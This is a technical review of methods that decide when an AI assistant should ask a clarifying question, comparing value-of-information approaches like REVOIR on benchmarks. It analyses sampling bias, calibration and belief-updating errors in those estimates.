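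How good the trade is depends on how much a question burdens the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate that REVOIR is better if the burden of each question is equivalent to more than 0.008 points of correctness. But their figures also imply an upper limit of about 0.022, because REVOIR's 1.9 questions raised correctness by 0.042. Above that limit, answering at once is better than REVOIR at any of the budgets tested. Dong and colleagues' higher penalty of 0.05 is well above it. With such a penalty built in, REVOIR might also have stopped asking, but this test used word budgets instead.

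Information gain did worse mainly because it stopped too late. At the largest budgets, it asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, information gain and the entropy threshold came close to REVOIR in correctness, and information gain had a slight edge. With GPT-5.4-mini, though, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

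CondAmbigQA is a fairly easy test for information gain. Each intent in the dataset has its own reference answer, so learning what the user means nearly always changes what the assistant should write. The theoretical objection to information gain is about questions that give the model information without changing its answer, and the model has few chances to ask such questions on this dataset.

One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did better with the simplest rule, answering at once, than with any of the methods that asked questions, provided it answered with more than minimal reasoning. When asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalize length or material on other readings, as long as the answer stayed on topic and covered the intended reading. With a penalty for extra words, like the one Berant and colleagues use, these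 long answers would have scored lower.

### Breakfast for someone with hidden preferences

REVOIR's largest gains were on ADAPT, the breakfast-making test described earlier. All the methods in this table use Llama 3.1 70B. Each score is the share of the user's preferences that the breakfast satisfied. "Seen" users are those whose profiles were available for training or as examples.

| Method | Seen users | New users | Questions |
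|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model decides | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2–22.4 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Model knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

The fine-tuned policy, Reflection-DPO, learned when to ask by training on this kind of task. REVOIR beat it by 13 to 15 points while asking about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR also beat a policy that always asks, even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking and the other methods could ask while cooking.

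The 56.0% figure is fairer. For seen users, the examples in REVOIR's prompt included the user's true profile, so part of the task was matching the user to a profile already in the prompt.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from comparing expected rewards. The version of REVOIR that keeps complete preference profiles uses this comparison to decide whether to ask, but without examples it did no better (35.0%) than a model that decided for itself and asked as many questions (36.1%). Keeping the same rule but giving each preference its own probability raised the result to 51.5%.

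The prompts may also have contributed. The prompt for separate preferences tells the model to consider many details, including cooking methods, seasoning, side dishes, drinks, dietary restrictions and portion sizes. The prompt for complete profiles has a much shorter list. A model with the longer list and some typical profiles might prepare a decent breakfast without asking anything, and two questions can hardly reveal everything a person wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't report a version with the longer list and the typical profiles but no questions, which would show how much the two questions added.

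### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model that thinks for longer makes this choice well without a separate program. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on CondAmbigQA at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. They used ReAct, a common prompt format in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each action, which here was either asking or answering.

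GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions above the "low" reasoning-effort setting, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly as effort rose. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The extra reasoning seems to go into composing a better answer instead of considering whether a question would help. Reasoning cannot reveal which film a user has in mind, though it can produce an answer that covers several possibilities.

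Two other papers support the same conclusion. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models that process images and text on tasks with hidden flaws or missing information. Stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 rarely chose to ask a question, although the questions that models did ask were highly accurate. This suggests that the models could spot the problem but went ahead anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models rewarded for reasoning more efficiently become better at withholding an answer when a task lacks information.

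But *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that reasoning led to more questions. On the same set of dialogues, Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions with an ordinary prompt, and 303 and 327 with two prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning. The models were older and weaker, and the count includes irrelevant questions. Prompting a model to reason may also differ from increasing the reasoning effort of a model already trained to reason. So the decline in questions found in some recent reasoning models may not hold for reasoning in general.

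The comparison's advantage may not hold for the strongest models either. Zhang and colleagues let eight models ask any number of questions in customer-service tasks. On telecom problems, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher, out of 100, than when it asked none. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. Its own choices about when to ask would be much harder for the comparison to improve on than those of the models in the REVOIR experiments.

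### A later comparison with newer models

The same study, published in October 2026, contains the closest thing to a replication so far, and the value-of-information rule did poorly in it. Zhang and colleagues adapted Dong and colleagues' method into a gate that checks each question before the user sees it. The model lists up to five interpretations of what the user needs and gives each a probability. It then proposes up to four questions and predicts the replies. The gate lets a question through if it is expected to raise the probability of the most likely interpretation by more than 0.27.

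Across eight models, the gate didn't reduce the burden on users. With the gate, the paper's measure of attention cost was 30.7, against 29.5 for unrestricted asking, and task reward was 47.4, against 49.4. One reason is that this version of the gate couldn't always block a question. In three of the four domains, a question that the gate still rejected after two revisions went to the user anyway.

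Zhang and colleagues then ran a stricter version with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, in which questions rejected by the calculation never reached the user. They combined this gate with a cap of one, two or three questions and compared it with the cap alone. The cap alone worked better. Both approaches asked questions about equally often, but adding the gate lowered the reward by 4.6 points at equal attention cost, and a model judge rated its questions 8.8 points lower out of 100.

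The gate never estimated rewards, so this doesn't refute the method. A rise in the probability of the likeliest interpretation equals the value of information only when naming the right interpretation earns the full reward and naming a wrong one earns nothing. In customer service, the reward depends on what the agent then does with the order or the phone line. Zhang and colleagues say they did not test the original method in its original setting.

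The result does show that the estimates can be badly wrong outside a guessing game. In a sample of 3,445 decisions, 82% of the best questions passed the threshold. Among those that passed, the estimated value had no correlation with the judge's rating.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the gate with an agent that checks each question against a record of what the user has already said. The gate trailed this agent by 2.2 points with GPT-4.1, and the gap grew with stronger models, to 3.2 points with GPT-5.4 and 6.1 with GPT-6 Astra. Perhaps a strong model's first choice of question is better than the one the gate substitutes for it. Nobody has yet published a test of the full reward comparison with a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the newest models in the REVOIR experiments were small ones such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

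All of these comparisons also rely on simulated users or stored answers, and how the simulated users behave can change which method does better. With one question allowed, checking questions against the record of earlier replies raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points when the simulated users revealed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Real people can be less helpful than either kind of simulated user. In Tang and colleagues' study, after an agent proposed a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

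## How much error comes from using only a few samples?

Suppose a program estimates that the answer to a question would raise the expected reward by 0.07 and that asking lowers it by 0.05. The net value of 0.02 means asking has the higher estimated reward, but a second run with new simulated replies might give −0.04. This error would arise even if the model described users perfectly, because the program simulates only a few of them. To isolate this error, the calculations below assume that the samples come from the right distributions. Figures without a named source are illustrations calculated from invented inputs.

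### Averages over five simulated users

The *standard error* of an average is its typical distance from the average that unlimited samples would give. It equals the standard deviation of a single sample divided by the square root of the number of samples. If the reward after a question varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over five simulated users has a standard error of 0.2/√5, or about 0.09. Averaging over twenty simulated users would halve the standard error.

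The decision depends on the difference between two averages, so errors in either one affect it. If the program scores answering immediately on five users and asking first on another five, the standard error of the difference is about 0.13. If it scores both options on the same five users, part of the error cancels, because a user who is hard to satisfy lowers both averages. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.8 across users, the standard error falls to about 0.06. The table shows how often the program would pick the wrong option if the errors follow a normal distribution.

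| True net value of the question (plus or minus) | Wrong choice, separate users | Wrong choice, same users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 44% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 19% |
| 0.10 | 21% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 6% | under 1% |

Using the same sampled users for both options takes no extra model calls, and REVOIR already judges both options against the same five intents. This reduces the error less when a question mainly benefits users for whom a guess would be wrong, because the rewards of the two options are then only weakly correlated.

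Because REVOIR doesn't draw its intents at random, its random error comes from the simulated replies and the judge's scores. Unequal weights make this error larger. With the weights in the film example (0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05), the weighted average of five scores has about as much random error as a plain average of three, if the errors in the scores are independent.

Model judges give different verdicts on identical inputs. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict, and it took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts may be steadier when the answers differ more in quality. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a benchmark of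 conversations gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

### The best of five questions looks better than it is

Dong and colleagues' algorithm and REVOIR both draft five questions and keep the one with the highest estimated value. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because a question is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest.

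Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the question with the highest estimate and t the one that is truly best. The estimate for w is at least as high as the estimate for t, and the true value of w is at most as high as that of t. Therefore

estimate(w) − value(w) ≥ estimate(t) − value(t)

The right-hand side averages zero because t doesn't depend on the errors and its estimate is right on average. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero.

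The effect grows with the number of candidates. Smith and Winkler calculate it for candidates that all have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.56 standard deviations with two candidates, 0.85 with three, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

Suppose each of five questions would raise the expected reward by 0.03, before subtracting a penalty of 0.05 for asking. The model should answer now, because the penalty is larger than the gain. But if each estimate of the gain has a standard error of 0.05, the highest of the five averages 0.03 + 1.16 × 0.05, or about 0.09, and it exceeds the penalty 88% of the time. With only one candidate question, the estimate would exceed the penalty 34% of the time.

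One such mistake loses only 0.02, but the program repeats the comparison after every reply. If each round were the same except for new errors, the model would ask about seven questions on average before answering, for a total loss of about 0.15. The earlier guarantee that the rule does at least as well as answering at once does not apply here, because it holds only when the values are correct.

Real candidates differ in value, which shrinks the effect, though by less than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected its figures. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 in the original table, even though the truly best option wins 73% of the time.

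The top-scoring option can also change from run to run. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a language model scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. The top-scoring version, or set of tied versions, stayed the same for 41% of the tables.

Errors that all the candidate questions share don't add to this bias. For example, the program subtracts the same estimate of the value of answering now from every question's score. If that estimate is 0.04 too low, all five questions look 0.04 better and their ranking doesn't change. The error can still lead the program to ask instead of answering, but an error in the other direction is just as likely. If the questions share only part of their error, the rest still adds to the bias. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the average excess for five equally good questions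 falls from 1.16 standard deviations to 0.82.

In question answering, REVOIR compares the best of five questions with a single draft answer. Choosing the question with the highest estimated reward inflates that estimate but not the answer's, which biases the comparison toward asking.

Drafting five answers for each belief would make the comparison fairer, but not completely fair. The program would then overrate the best draft both before and after the question, but more so after a reply that settles the intent, because each draft's score would rest on one judgment instead of a weighted average of five and so would be noisier. With random errors of one point on the judge's ten-point scale and the weights from the film example, this extra overrating alone would add about 0.05 to the apparent value of a question that fully reveals the intent.

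### Random changes in belief look like information

A second bias can arise even with only one candidate question. Suppose the user is equally likely to want either of two things, and a right guess earns a reward of 1. The model considers asking "Shall I go ahead?", to which every user would say yes. The reply gives no information about which thing the user wants, so the model's probability for each should stay at 0.5.

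In Dong and colleagues' algorithm, however, the model estimates the probabilities again after each imagined reply. If it estimates 0.6 and 0.4 half the time and 0.4 and 0.6 the other half, the best guess seems to be worth 0.6 either way. The algorithm therefore calculates a gain of 0.10 from the empty question, although a guess would still be right only half the time.

The cause is the same convexity that makes real information valuable. Any variation in the updated beliefs can raise the average value of the best answer, whether or not it reflects something the user said. This can happen even when the updated beliefs average back to the original one, as 0.6 and 0.4 do when the original belief is 0.5.

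The false gain appears only when random error can change which answer looks best. If the belief is 0.9 and 0.1, the same swings of 0.1 give the best answer a value of 1.0 or 0.8. These average 0.9, so there is no false gain. If the belief is 0.55 and 0.45, the best answer's value is 0.65 or 0.55, which average 0.6, so the false gain is 0.05. A good hedge also prevents the false gain. If the belief is 0.5 and an answer covering both readings earns 0.7, that answer stays the best choice because the swings raise the others to at most 0.6.

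The example also assumes that the model stated its original belief correctly. If that statement varied just as much, the value of answering now would also come out at 0.6, and the false gain would disappear.

The effect can be larger when there are many possible answers, because the program picks the highest of many unsteady probabilities. This may partly explain why the program in the animal game overvalued its first question so much. One could check by having the model give its probabilities several times at the same point in the game. Averaging the runs would reduce the error if the top animal changes from run to run, but not if the same animal keeps getting too high a probability.

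Random swings in a model's beliefs are easier to detect over several rounds. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for predictable updates, such as a drift toward what the model already believed, so it would miss swings that are equally likely to go either way. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls.

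To apply that idea here, let p be the probability of the first intent, and measure movement by the squared change in p and uncertainty by p(1 − p). When p goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the movement is 0.01 and uncertainty falls by 0.01, so the two match and no error is visible. After a second empty question, p either stays at 0.6 or falls to 0.4. The movement in this step averages 0.02, but uncertainty stays at 0.24.

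### The same problem in health economics and experimental design

Statisticians call this kind of calculation *nested Monte Carlo*. Monte Carlo means estimating by random sampling, and it is nested when each sample in an outer average needs its own inner estimate. When a program estimates the value of asking a question, the replies are the outer samples, and the beliefs and rewards after each reply are the inner estimates.

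Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues prove in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) that applying a strictly convex function to a noisy but unbiased inner estimate biases the result upward. The value of the best answer is piecewise linear, so the bias arises only when the noise changes which answer looks best, as in the example. More outer samples don't remove the bias. With fifty imagined replies instead of five, the program would arrive at the false gain of 0.10 more consistently.

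According to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024), the standard nested estimate of information gain is also too high on average, so replacing the value of information with information gain doesn't avoid the problem. Doubling the number of inner samples roughly halves this average overestimate.

When health economists estimate how much a study would improve the choice of treatment, they subtract the value of deciding now from the value of deciding after the study. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods* that sampling error inflates both values, so it is hard to say in advance whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

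*Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) notes that the usual estimate of the value of perfect information is too low on average. Suppose two intents are equally likely and a program draws five samples at random. The intent drawn more often makes up 69% of the samples on average, so guessing seems to be worth 0.69 instead of 0.5, and perfect information 0.31 instead of 0.5. A program that uses this estimate as an upper limit on the value of any question might answer too readily.

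Nested estimates also need far more samples than ordinary averages. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many samples, while Fang and colleagues put the figure at eight times for the standard nested method. The closest equivalent to a clarifying question is an imperfect study. For estimating the value of such a study, *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (Hironaka, Giles and colleagues, 2019) gives a rate that works out at between eight and sixteen times. The method proposed in that paper reduces this to four times by combining many rough estimates with fewer, more precise corrections.

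*Estimating the expected value of partial perfect information in health economic evaluations* cites advice to use about 10,000 outer samples with 10,000 inner samples for each, or about 100 million evaluations in total. REVOIR uses five imagined replies per question, but each reply leads to several calls to a language model, while a health economist's sample is usually a calculation in a mathematical model.

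### Remedies and their price

The simplest remedy for the optimizer's curse is to estimate the winning question's value again with fresh samples and discard the first estimate. In the example with five questions worth 0.03 each, the second estimate averages 0.03, and the chance of wrongly asking falls from 88% to 34%. By the earlier count, this would add 60 calls to REVOIR's 313. It wouldn't correct the bias from noisy beliefs, because an empty question would show a false gain in the fresh samples too.

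Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to shrink each estimate toward a value that seemed plausible beforehand. Suppose past questions added 0.03 on average, their true gains varied with a standard deviation of 0.025, and an estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The weight on the estimate is the variance of the true gains divided by that variance plus the variance of the error:

0.025² / (0.025² + 0.05²) = 0.2

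An estimate of 0.09 then shrinks to 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.042. This is below the 0.05 penalty for asking, so the model answers. It would ask only if an estimate exceeded 0.13, which would happen 11% of the time in the example.

Shrinking the estimates takes no extra calls, but Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities come from. A designer could collect them from past conversations, but probabilities from easy requests would keep the model from asking useful questions about hard ones. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate the typical value and the spread from a whole group of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, mentions a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's that also used this method.

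When the model's stated beliefs are noisy, the program can ask for the belief several times after each imagined reply and average the statements before picking the best answer. In the two-intent example, this reduces the false gain from 0.10 to about 0.04 with four statements and 0.02 with sixteen. If the program instead picks the best answer for each statement separately and averages the values afterward, the false gain stays at 0.10.

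This takes less computation for closed questions because they have so few possible replies. Rainforth and colleagues show that when the set of outcomes is fixed, estimating each outcome's value separately restores the ordinary rate, at which four times as many samples halve the error. Using four statements per reply instead of one would increase the number of calls in Dong and colleagues' algorithm from 17 to 47.

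Two statements are enough for a rough correction. Hironaka and colleagues compare an estimate from all the inner samples with the average of the estimates from each half, and the same idea applies here. In the example, the best guess seems to be worth 0.60 when the program uses each statement alone, and 0.55 on average when it first averages the two. Subtracting the difference of 0.05 from 0.55 gives 0.50, the true value. The correction is exact here only because of the numbers chosen, and it would usually leave some bias.

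Averaging repeated outputs doesn't help if they are identical, as they normally would be in REVOIR's question-answering tests, which use no randomness. A rating could also depend on irrelevant wording, and the program would have to vary the prompt to average out that effect. Yagubyan found that rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of tested cases.

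The program can also include a meaningless question as a control. If "Shall I go ahead?" seems to add 0.10, a gain of that size can come from noise, and the program can subtract 0.10 from the other questions' values. A control takes as many calls as any other candidate, which is 60 for REVOIR and three for Dong and colleagues' algorithm with yes-or-no replies. One control is a noisy measurement, and averaging controls over many requests would correct too much where one answer is clearly best. Using the highest score from five meaningless questions would also account for some of the optimizer's curse. Neither algorithm includes a control.

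Finally, a program can save its extra samples for close decisions. With the shared users from the first table, choosing correctly 95% of the time takes about 18 simulated users if the true net value is 0.05, and about 110 if it is 0.02. In the second case, a wrong choice loses only 0.02, so the program needs a limit on the number of users, after which it takes the option that is ahead. It also shouldn't stop as soon as one option seems to have a clear lead, because checking after every new user makes it more likely that the choice will rest on a run of lucky scores.

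## Are the model's guesses about users and answers accurate enough?

Simulating a thousand users instead of five gives a steadier estimate of a question's value, but it doesn't fix the model's errors about what users want, how they reply or which answers are correct. Those errors can make a useful question look worthless or a useless one look valuable. As before, figures without a named source are illustrations.

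### Intents the model never lists

If every intent on the model's list calls for the same answer, no reply can change that answer, so every question looks worthless. An incomplete list can also make a question look less valuable than it is, though to a lesser degree. In the *Miracle on 34th Street* example, the model listed five versions, and asking which one the user meant added 0.30 to the expected reward. Suppose it had listed only the two cinema films, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An answer naming both actors would then seem to earn 0.80 from every user. Asking first would still earn 0.90, so the question would seem to add only 0.10. With a penalty of 0.20 for asking, the model would answer at once, and the 25% of users who wanted a television version would get a useless answer.

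An open question can also bring a reply that the model didn't expect. A user could say "the 1973 TV film" even if that version isn't on the list of intents. REVOIR revises the list after each real reply, so it could then add that version. The calculation leaves out this benefit because every simulated user has one of the listed intents.

How the program collects the intents makes a large difference. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78% of the calls. When the prompt told it to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A every time. But when they asked for a list of such answers in a single call, or for the probabilities themselves, the model was nearly exact. They measured the error as total variation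 distance, the share of the probability that would have to move to make two distributions match. Across five tasks of this kind, the average error was 0.52 with separate calls and 0.03 with a single call.

A program that runs the same prompt many times and counts the results could therefore get the same reading every time. Zhang and Choi's Intent-Sim, which samples ten simulated replies, has this risk. Dong and colleagues' algorithm and REVOIR are safer because a single call produces all the probabilities or intents. However, Jang and colleagues' prompts stated the target, whereas an assistant has to work out what users might mean.

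The narrowing seems to come largely from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 2's average distance from the target rose at every stage of this training, from 0.24 to 0.44.

*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when models translated ambiguous Chinese sentences into English. Models without instruction tuning captured more of the possible meanings in some cases, while tuned models were overconfident. The researchers also asked twelve tuned models directly whether a sentence was ambiguous. On their own dataset, the models were right 43–63% of the time, although always answering "no" would have been right 58% of the time. Reasoning step by step helped in most cases. When one model's reasoning failed, it had sometimes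 missed the ambiguity and sometimes settled on one reading too early.

Training can also widen the list of readings a model considers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to list several readings of a request with an answer to each. They rewarded the models for covering the valid answers when a request was ambiguous and for leaving out spurious ones when it was clear. The trained models covered more of the valid answers than the baseline models did.

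Another option is to collect intents from several models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models repeat themselves and resemble one another in open-ended writing. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extended the comparison to 23 models and 13 languages. Answers from the same model scored 0.857 on its similarity scale and those from different models 0.750, so switching models added more variety than running one model again.

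*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the similarity between answers in the original study arises because they all respond to the same prompt. It also finds that changing the prompt reliably increases variety, which is cheaper than running several models. All three studies concern open-ended writing, so they are only indirect evidence about how many interpretations of a request a model would find.

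A list can also contain intents that no user has, which makes the model more likely to ask a question. Suppose a request is clear, but the model adds four invented intents to its list and gives each a small rating. It could then give the real intent a probability of only 71%, as in the film example. Asking a question could seem to raise the expected reward by as much as 0.29, even though the model's answer was already right.

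### Doubt about the facts

Even with a complete list, the probabilities can be wrong. A model's beliefs are *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often its guesses are right, so that guesses it gives 80% are right 80% of the time. Dong and colleagues compared the probability of the model's top guess with how often that guess was right. The match was reasonable for animals and worse for medical diagnoses, perhaps because symptoms are an unreliable guide to disease. They checked only the top guess, but the value of a question also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other guesses.

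Overconfidence before a question makes the model answer too soon. Suppose a correct diagnosis earns a reward of 10, and the model gives its best guess a probability of 98% when it is right only 80% of the time. The model would then calculate that no question could add more than 0.2 to the expected reward, although learning the truth would add 2. Overconfidence after an imagined reply has the opposite effect. It makes the model overestimate how much the question would tell it, and so ask when it should answer. In the animal game, the second error must have been larger, since the program greatly overvalued its first question.

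The two games also differ in what the user knows. Someone playing the animal game knows which animal they chose, but a patient can describe symptoms and usually doesn't know the disease. Missing facts, which the user often can't supply, also change the value of asking about the user's intent.

In the Louisville example, suppose the user means the men's team with probability 0.6 and the women's with probability 0.4, would reply clearly, and can't get an answer covering both. The value of asking then depends on how reliably the model knows each total:

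| What the model knows | Men's total right | Women's total right | Answer now | Ask first | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both totals | 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| The women's total less reliably | 90% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Both totals, after a search | 95% | 95% | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

A program that doesn't account for gaps in the model's knowledge would calculate the question's value as 0.40 when it is actually 0.20. With a penalty of 0.30 for asking, the program would ask when it should answer. A search can restore most of the question's value, so a model that is unsure of both the user's intent and the facts may need to ask and search.

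REVOIR has no reliable way to detect this ignorance. In its tests, the judge scoring the final answers compares them with a reference answer and checks for contradictions. During planning there is no reference answer, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues drop that check. The planning prompt mentions factual correctness, but its steps cover only whether the answer addresses the intent, is complete and stays on topic. The same model writes and scores the answer, so if it has the wrong total for the women's team, it will probably also accept that total when scoring.

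Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, measured how far a model can overrate its own answers, and then corrected for it. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered factual questions about obscure subjects, either from memory or after retrieving documents. A right answer earned 1 from memory. After retrieval it earned less, a factor γ between 0.1 and 0.65. The model should therefore retrieve if

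γ × (chance of being right with documents) ≥ chance of being right from memory

If those chances are 58% and 25%, retrieving is worth 0.29 at γ = 0.5, so the model should retrieve. At γ = 0.4, retrieving is worth 0.23, so it should answer from memory.

The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to the chance of being right from memory. Among answers with similar confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.618. Since the model got only 22.6% of the test questions right from memory, most of that gap must have been overconfidence. Ding and colleagues used questions with known answers to convert each level of stated confidence into the share of answers that were right. This reduced the gap to 0.029. They then put the corrected chances in the prompt and let the model decide:

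| Method | Retrieved | Correct | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model decides with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Reasoning and corrected chances | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The corrected probabilities raised the reward by only 0.01, less than the reasoning did, but they made the model retrieve more often when the penalty for retrieval was low and less often when it was high.

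A game with three boxes gives a clearer result. One box contains a prize, and the model can either choose a box immediately or check one first, but checking shrinks the prize. When the prompt gave the probability for each box, the model followed the optimal strategy in 94% of games, compared with 23% without them. With the probabilities but no reasoning, it did so in only 20%. So even a small model can judge whether information is worth a smaller reward if it has accurate probabilities and can reason about them.

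In a third task, the model had to read a data file whose format it could guess from the filename or find out by running tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it always ran a test before its first attempt, regardless of how the penalty for a test compared with the penalty for an attempt. A model trained with estimated probabilities for each format in its prompt adapted to the relative penalties, and its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first model.

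In all these tasks, the information came from documents, boxes or tests, never from a user. To correct a model's guesses about users in the same way, a designer would need records of past requests and what each user meant. Those records are harder to get than factual questions with known answers, and a correction based on one kind of request might not work for another.

A judge that has the reference answer can catch false totals, but it makes other errors. In the REVOIR study, annotators rated the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 pairs. In the other 57, the judge's choice matched the annotator's 41 times (72%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The judge's instructions also reward answers that have more depth than the reference. The judge can't check the extra detail against the reference, so fluent but false additions could earn credit.

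Wording or completeness also affects the score a lot. The reference answers themselves scored 0.995, but when Llama 3.1 8B was given the reference answers and put them in its own words, its versions scored only 0.62. That drop is much larger than the differences between the methods in the test. The model may have left out facts or introduced errors, or the judge may have favored the original wording.

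### What the model believes after a reply

The proof that a free question can't hurt on average assumes that the beliefs after the possible replies average to the current belief. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Two studies have tested language models for it and found opposite errors.

*Martingale Score* compares a model's starting belief with the change in that belief as it reasons. If the model updates correctly, the starting belief doesn't predict the direction of the change. But in 51 of 54 tests with step-by-step reasoning, higher starting beliefs tended to rise more, which means the models became entrenched in those beliefs. The effect at each step was small. A belief that started 10 percentage points higher rose by about 0.4 points more on forecasting questions and about 1 point more on questions about values. Forecasts tended to be less accurate when entrenchment was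 stronger. The study tested models reasoning alone, so it doesn't show how they respond to a user.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* gave five leading models the results of experiments and found that they overreacted, changing their beliefs too much, especially after the first results. The earlier measure could make even a perfect reasoner seem to overreact, because when noise makes a starting belief look too high, the next measurement will usually be lower. The study corrected this flaw and still found overreaction. The flaw would have made entrenchment harder to detect, so it can't explain the earlier finding.

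A user's reply is new information, so it is more like an experimental result than a further step of reasoning. If models overreact to replies too, they will overestimate the value of asking questions. In the earlier Louisville example, this kind of overreaction raised the estimate from 0.20 to 0.26. Entrenchment would instead make the model underestimate that value and answer too soon.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran a closer test in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using Twenty Questions. Each model judged how likely every reply was for every animal it was considering. A program then applied Bayes' rule to these judgments to calculate what the model should believe, and compared that with the belief the model stated.

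Without reasoning, the five models' beliefs drifted far from the calculated one after a few replies. By the end, the probability they gave the right animal was at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by an exact program that chose its own questions, and the weaker models almost never identified the animal. The three models with a reasoning mode did much better when using it. The best, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten replies. In a separate task about classifying invented proteins, where the prompt stated all the relevant probabilities, it matched the exact program.

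The Twenty Questions part of this test checks only whether a model's guesses are consistent with each other. A model that wrongly treats penguins as able to fly could update its guesses perfectly after learning that the animal can't fly, and still rule out penguins when a penguin is the right answer.

Choudhury and colleagues had found that predicting replies from intents works better than having the model restate its belief. Their method, BED-LLM, calculates the updates outside the model. Filbry and colleagues, however, found that modern reasoning models did about as well when they stated the updated beliefs themselves. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, likewise found that larger, more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely.

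How a program asks for the beliefs still matters. Filbry and colleagues had models give probabilities for related future events, such as a film scoring above one level or above a higher one. When each question had its own chat, the probabilities contradicted one another in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Asking all the questions in one chat reduced contradictions to 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma.

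Dong and colleagues' algorithm resembles the first arrangement, since the model restates its belief separately after each imagined reply. A single prompt containing the current belief and all the imagined replies might produce more consistent numbers, and it would require fewer calls.

### Losing track over several questions

A model that calculates each update exactly can still go wrong if it misreads the replies. *CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built to help people find books they only vaguely remembered. The system started from real requests on the website Goodreads, asked up to nine questions, and searched a collection of 1,877 books. A language model with access to the right book's description played the user.

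In one version, the program kept a probability for every book and updated it by Bayes' rule after each reply. The right book tended to fall in the ranking as the program asked more questions, although the extra information should have helped. Chi and colleagues explain that a single false or misunderstood reply could shift the probabilities so far that they were hard to correct with later replies. The search program also handled short replies badly because it was trained on full descriptions of books.

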